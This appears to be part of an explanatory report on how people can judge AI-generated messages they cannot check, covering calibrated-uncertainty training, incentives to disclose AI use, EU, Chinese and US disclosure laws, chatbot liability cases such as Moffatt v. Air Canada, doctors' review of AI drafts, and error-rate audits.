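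When an AI is unsure, abstaining is better than answering with false confidence, but describing the uncertainty honestly is better than either. Band and colleagues object to abstention because it doesn't tell the reader which answers are plausible or how likely each one is. Their objection is strongest when the reader is a doctor who can order a test to distinguish between the possible diagnoses. A patient who can't order a test may benefit less from the extra detail.

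The training has two steps. First, the researchers had a model write many paragraphs in response to the same request, and had another model combine them into one summary whose confidence in each claim reflected how often it appeared. A claim found in 90% of the paragraphs would be stated with high confidence, and one found in 5% with low confidence. They trained the original model to write like these summaries. Second, they used reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model wrote a paragraph about each question, a stand-in for the reader predicted the answer from the paragraph, and the model received the reward described above.

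The researchers applied this to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Forecasts based on its text were significantly better calibrated than forecasts based on text from models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This held whether people or software read the text, and also for scientific and biomedical questions and biographies, which the training had not covered. Better calibration doesn't by itself show better discernment, but the reward favours both.

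Whether a paragraph is calibrated in this sense depends on who reads it. A paragraph that helps a doctor make calibrated forecasts may mislead a patient who takes "I estimate a 30% chance" to mean "probably not, so I can forget about it". Calibration is also no longer guaranteed if a doctor or another program rewords the paragraph before the patient sees it. In principle, developers could train a model with patients as its readers and the doctor's edits included, but someone would have to collect the patients' forecasts and check which came true.

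Most later methods leave out the reader. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback both compare a model's wording with how consistently it repeats its answers, which takes less work because it needs neither a reader nor a known answer. But they don't penalise a model for confidently repeating the same mistake, whereas Band and colleagues' reward would, because the model's readers would be confidently wrong.

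### Cars that signal to pedestrians

Some machines have to signal to strangers who have only seconds to respond. A human driver can nod or wave to let a pedestrian cross, so designers of automated vehicles have proposed external displays, such as light strips or text on the front of the car, to show that it is about to stop. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz had 18 people cross a virtual street, some of whom met cars with faulty displays. Participants trusted the cars highly from the start. Wrong signals sharply reduced that trust, but it soon recovered. The study was very small, and people may be more careful on a real road. Even a correct display applies only to its own car, and a pedestrian who thinks it means the road is clear may step in front of a car in the next lane. Unlike a patient reading a clinic's reply, though, a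 pedestrian can watch whether the car is slowing down before stepping off the kerb.

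## What can senders, companies and governments do when bystanders cannot judge for themselves?

Patients and callers can rarely check what they are told. Someone has to either give them the means to judge or judge for them, and people disagree about which.

### Who should carry the burden?

On one view, senders and companies should tell people when they use AI and let them decide what to make of it. The best argument is that only the bystander knows what depends on the answer. An airline can't tell whether a caller is just comparing refund rules or is about to spend a month's rent on a ticket. People who know AI is involved can also object, ask for a person or go elsewhere. The European Commission takes this view of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), writing that people who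 know they are dealing with AI can avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust".

The main objection to disclosure is that knowing AI wrote something doesn't tell the reader whether it is right. The AI labels that researchers have tested mostly shifted average trust without helping readers spot errors, and a caller gains little from a warning if there is no other number to ring. Kovalchuk (2026) makes a related argument in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the new European rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't by themselves remove the wider threats to democracy.

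The other view is that whoever deploys the AI should make it safe to trust. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose an airline's AI agent has the wrong refund rule on file. If 10,000 callers each spend five minutes checking the rule, together they spend more than 800 hours. An employee could correct the file in one hour. The callers would also have to do the same checking again with the next company they dealt with.

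But the deployer saves money by checking less, and it decides what counts as safe enough. A careful clinic and a careless one send replies that look much the same, so patients can't reward the careful one. This view therefore depends on an outsider who can inspect the deployer or penalize it.

The case for putting the burden on deployers is stronger when recipients care about accuracy than when they care about effort or sincerity. Deployers can check accuracy because they hold the drafts, corrections and complaints, but checking a chatbot's condolences does not make them the sender's own. The sender can only be honest that a chatbot wrote them.

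### Why senders keep quiet

Senders who disclose that they used AI lose trust, and those exposed by somebody else lose more. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann describe three ways for an organisation to respond. It can leave disclosure to each person, require it of everyone, or try to make AI use seem normal so that people lose less trust by admitting it. They think the threat of exposure can make people obey a compulsory rule if the organisation enforces it strictly, for instance with AI detectors. However, detectors also accuse writers who did not use AI.

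A worked example shows how the incentives change. A clinic has an AI draft ready to send, and every figure is an invented number of points that covers trust, time and money. Telling the patient about the AI costs 10 points. Silence costs nothing unless somebody exposes the AI use, and then it costs 20 points plus any fine. The expected cost of silence is therefore

*chance of exposure* × (20 + *fine*)

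A doctor can also check the draft before sending it, which takes time worth 4 points.

| | Disclose | Send unread, say nothing | Check, say nothing | Cheapest for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure voluntary, 10% chance of exposure | −10 | −2 | −6 | Send unread, say nothing |
| Disclosure voluntary, 60% chance of exposure | −10 | −12 | −16 | Disclose |
| Disclosure compulsory, 10% chance, fine of 50 | −10 | −7 | −11 | Send unread, say nothing |
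| Disclosure compulsory, 10% chance, fine of 100 | −10 | −12 | −16 | Disclose |
| Disclosure compulsory only for unchecked drafts, 10% chance, fine of 50 | −10 | −7 | −6 | Check, say nothing |

When disclosure is voluntary and exposure is rare, a clinic that discloses loses five times as much as one that stays silent. Making disclosure compulsory does not change this by itself. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the fine for staying silent has to exceed 80 points before a clinic loses less by disclosing.

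The last row is best for the patient, who mainly wants correct advice. When checked drafts are exempt from the disclosure rule, the sender's best option is to check the draft, even if the fine is too small to make anyone disclose.

A voluntary guarantee does less. Suppose the clinic announces that AI drafted the reply and a doctor checked it, and that this cuts the loss of trust from 10 points to 3. The doctor's time adds the equivalent of 4 points, for a total of 7, so the clinic still does better by staying silent and losing 2. This estimate may be optimistic, because trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments when senders added that a person had checked the work.

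The exemption also has a weakness. It is much harder to prove that a doctor didn't read a draft than that AI wrote it. If the chance of exposure is only 2%, sending the draft unread loses 1.4 points and checking it loses 4.4, so there is again an incentive to send it unread. A record of how long each draft was open would help, though a doctor can leave a draft open without reading it.

### What if people could see how good the AI is?

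Disclosing that a system is AI is different from disclosing how well it works. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind in *When Life Gives You AI*. They drew on the economist George Akerlof's explanation of how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't. His example was used cars, the bad ones being known in America as "lemons". Buyers will pay only for average quality, so sellers of good cars leave, and the average falls further.

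The researchers had 330 people each make 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. (One sentence in the paper gives 15% as the lemons' error rate, but the payoffs fit only 15% accuracy.) Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the researchers did not tell participants how many.

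Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, but a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. A smaller group, all of whom faced nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify every lemon. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision and learned straight away whether each decision was right.

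The table gives the chance, calculated from these figures, that a decision would be right if a participant handed it to one of the systems that looked best. Based on earlier studies, people working alone could expect to be right about 55% of the time.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Accuracy score | Accuracy and data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| Six | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
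| Nine | 23% | 34% | 90% |

The score should make the AI systems worth using when there are six lemons, when they otherwise would not be. If there are nine lemons, sensible people should ignore the systems unless they have full information.

Participants who saw the accuracy score handed over decisions about as often as those who saw only names, but they chose better systems. They got about 1.2 more decisions right in every ten with three lemons, about 0.8 more with six, and about 0.3 more with nine, though the last gain could be due to chance. Full information added about three correct decisions in ten. People who had it still handed over only 58% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust as explanations, but did not test them.

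People who saw only names learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. They overestimated how common lemons were when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

Unlike a typical AI label, the accuracy score left overall reliance unchanged and helped people tell good systems from bad ones. But these participants could choose their system and a patient can't, so such a score is most useful to whoever buys the clinic's software. A patient who saw it would know how much to trust the replies on average, but not which ones were wrong. Real products also differ less in accuracy than the 90% and 15% systems in the study, so the gains from a label would probably be smaller.

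### What must people disclose by law?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that supply chatbots, voice agents and similar systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, an AI agent should disclose whom it is acting for, and should disclose what it is when somebody asks. It may also need to repeat the notice in conversations about health, money, legal help or complaints. A general line such as "Services on this website use AI" is not enough under the guidelines.

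Most recipients fall outside these rules. The guidelines exclude customer service staff who use AI to help them write, and AI replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent. Organisations must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, but private correspondence doesn't count as published, even when it is professional, and neither does a summary that only the person who asked for it can see. A patient in Europe may therefore receive an AI-drafted reply with no notice.

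Published text does not need the label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission requires the reviewer to have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or giving cursory approval is not enough. Readers should also be able to find out who is responsible. This arrangement is close to the last row of the payoff table. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

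Suppliers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave suppliers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before August. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The postponed rules include the Act's main requirement on reliability. The European Commission's *Article 15* page explains that suppliers of high-risk systems must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. These instructions go to the company that uses the system, so a job applicant may never see them. Separately, employers will have to tell applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them.

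China's rules cover more content. Under the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, AI services must add visible labels to certain kinds of content and hidden ones to the file data. Platforms then check each upload and add one of three notices:

- the content is AI-generated, if the file data show it;
- it may be, if the person who uploaded it declares so;
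- it is suspected to be, if the platform detects signs of AI.

The three notices indicate how certain it is where the content came from, not whether it is true. They resemble the red notice in Lin and Zhang's experiment, which made people more inclined to believe false posts. Users can also ask a service for content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep records for at least six months.

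China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, partly because of the labelling rules. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts in one campaign. The campaign also targeted false information, impersonation and vulgar material, so these figures don't show how often people failed to label something.

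In the United States, the states have written most of the rules on disclosure. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, comes closest to the patient's case. When a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, the message must include a notice saying so and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can leave out both if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI when a customer clearly asks, and requires some licensed professionals to disclose it upfront in high-risk conversations. Maine requires a notice when a business's chatbot could mislead a reasonable customer into thinking it is human.

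| | What the bystander learns | What they learn about reliability |
|---|---|---|
| EU, chatbots and agents | That it is AI and, for agents, whom it acts for | Nothing |
| EU, published text | That AI wrote or altered it | Nothing from a label; no label should mean that somebody checked |
| China | That content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated | Nothing |
| California, clinical messages | That AI wrote it, and how to reach a person | Nothing from a notice; no notice should mean that a professional checked |
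| Utah and Maine | That it is AI, in some conversations | Nothing |

None of these rules gives the bystander an error rate. A missing notice in Europe or California provides the most useful information about reliability, but only to people who know about the exemption and believe the sender obeyed the law.

### When the company has to pay

Liability can protect people who never learn how reliable a system is. The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the page it linked to on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

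In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal disagreed. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

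The ruling makes companies responsible for checking their chatbots' answers, but awards of this size give them little incentive to do so. If one wronged customer in 50 brings a claim and wins C$812, each wrong answer costs the airline about C$16 on average, far less than the refund. Regulators can act for everyone at once, and in Utah a business can't defend a breach of the state's consumer laws by blaming the AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether company chatbots became more accurate after *Moffatt*.

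A later American case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), went the other way. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected Walters's defamation claim, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the output. The two cases involve different areas of law, and the journalist had chosen to use ChatGPT, whereas Air Canada had put its chatbot in front of its customers. Still, the contrast gives companies a reason to add standing disclaimers, which may help them in court even though they don't help readers find the errors.

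Courts can also hold the person who used the AI responsible. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports one such ruling. Liability protects bystanders only if someone can find the user and the user can pay.

### A person who answers for the text

When a message names a person, the recipient has somebody to complain to and the named person has a reason to read the draft. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some experimental support for the second effect. Students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Those held accountable for other things, such as response speed, did not benefit in the same way. If a clinic judges doctors by how fast they clear their messages, they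 may therefore sign drafts without checking them much.

Doctors also miss errors when they do look. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors answered patient messages with the help of AI drafts, a few of which contained deliberate errors. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. Human review protects patients only to the extent that reviewers catch errors. If 10% of drafts are wrong and doctors catch half of the errors, one in twenty replies sent under a doctor's name is still wrong.

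A clinic can measure that share by slipping a few known errors into the drafts and stopping them before they reach a patient.

### A way to reach a human

European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a company makes an important decision about them entirely by computer. Since June 2026, a separate EU directive has let consumers who buy financial services at a distance ask for a human when the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to disclose that callers are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't give callers a general right to speak to a human instead.

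Most customers in Gartner's survey considered this option essential, but there is much less evidence that it improves outcomes. The Chinese lender's experiment, in which humans took over from the AI callers, measured repayments, so it can't show whether the borrowers got fairer treatment.

The option to ask for a human helps most with failures that callers notice, such as an agent that can't understand a booking number. It helps least when the agent confidently misstates a refund rule, because a caller who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask. A company could address some of these unnoticed errors by transferring callers itself whenever the agent's confidence is low or the amount at stake is large.

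### Published error rates and audits

The best evidence that publishing information about quality helps comes from outside AI. Erlei and colleagues review research in which posting restaurants' hygiene grades improved their practices and drew customers to cleaner ones. Compulsory nutrition labels also changed what people bought. When labelling was voluntary, makers of good products disclosed but makers of bad ones often didn't. Published ratings of hospitals and doctors influenced patients' choices but also led some providers to avoid sicker patients, who make the figures look worse. A company that publishes its agent's error rate could similarly keep difficult questions out of the count. Callers gain if it sends those questions to a well-trained person, but not if it simply refuses to answer them.

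Bystanders benefit more when senders improve their practices than when bystanders can make better choices. A patient in a town with one clinic can't switch to another, but still benefits if the clinic improves its replies to avoid publishing a bad figure.

Measuring the error rate need not be expensive. Suppose a pharmacist and a doctor check 400 randomly chosen replies and find 12 wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Separate figures by topic would help patients decide which replies to question, but would require larger samples. If 40 of the 400 replies concern medicines and two of those are wrong, the true error rate for medicines could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

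An outside auditor should choose which replies to check, because a clinic that picks its own can leave out the bad ones. Oumi and Xu's team have audited search summaries without Google's help, but searchers don't see the audit findings beside the summary. Auditing a clinic or an airline is harder because only the organisation can hand over its private messages. A regulator would probably have to require access.
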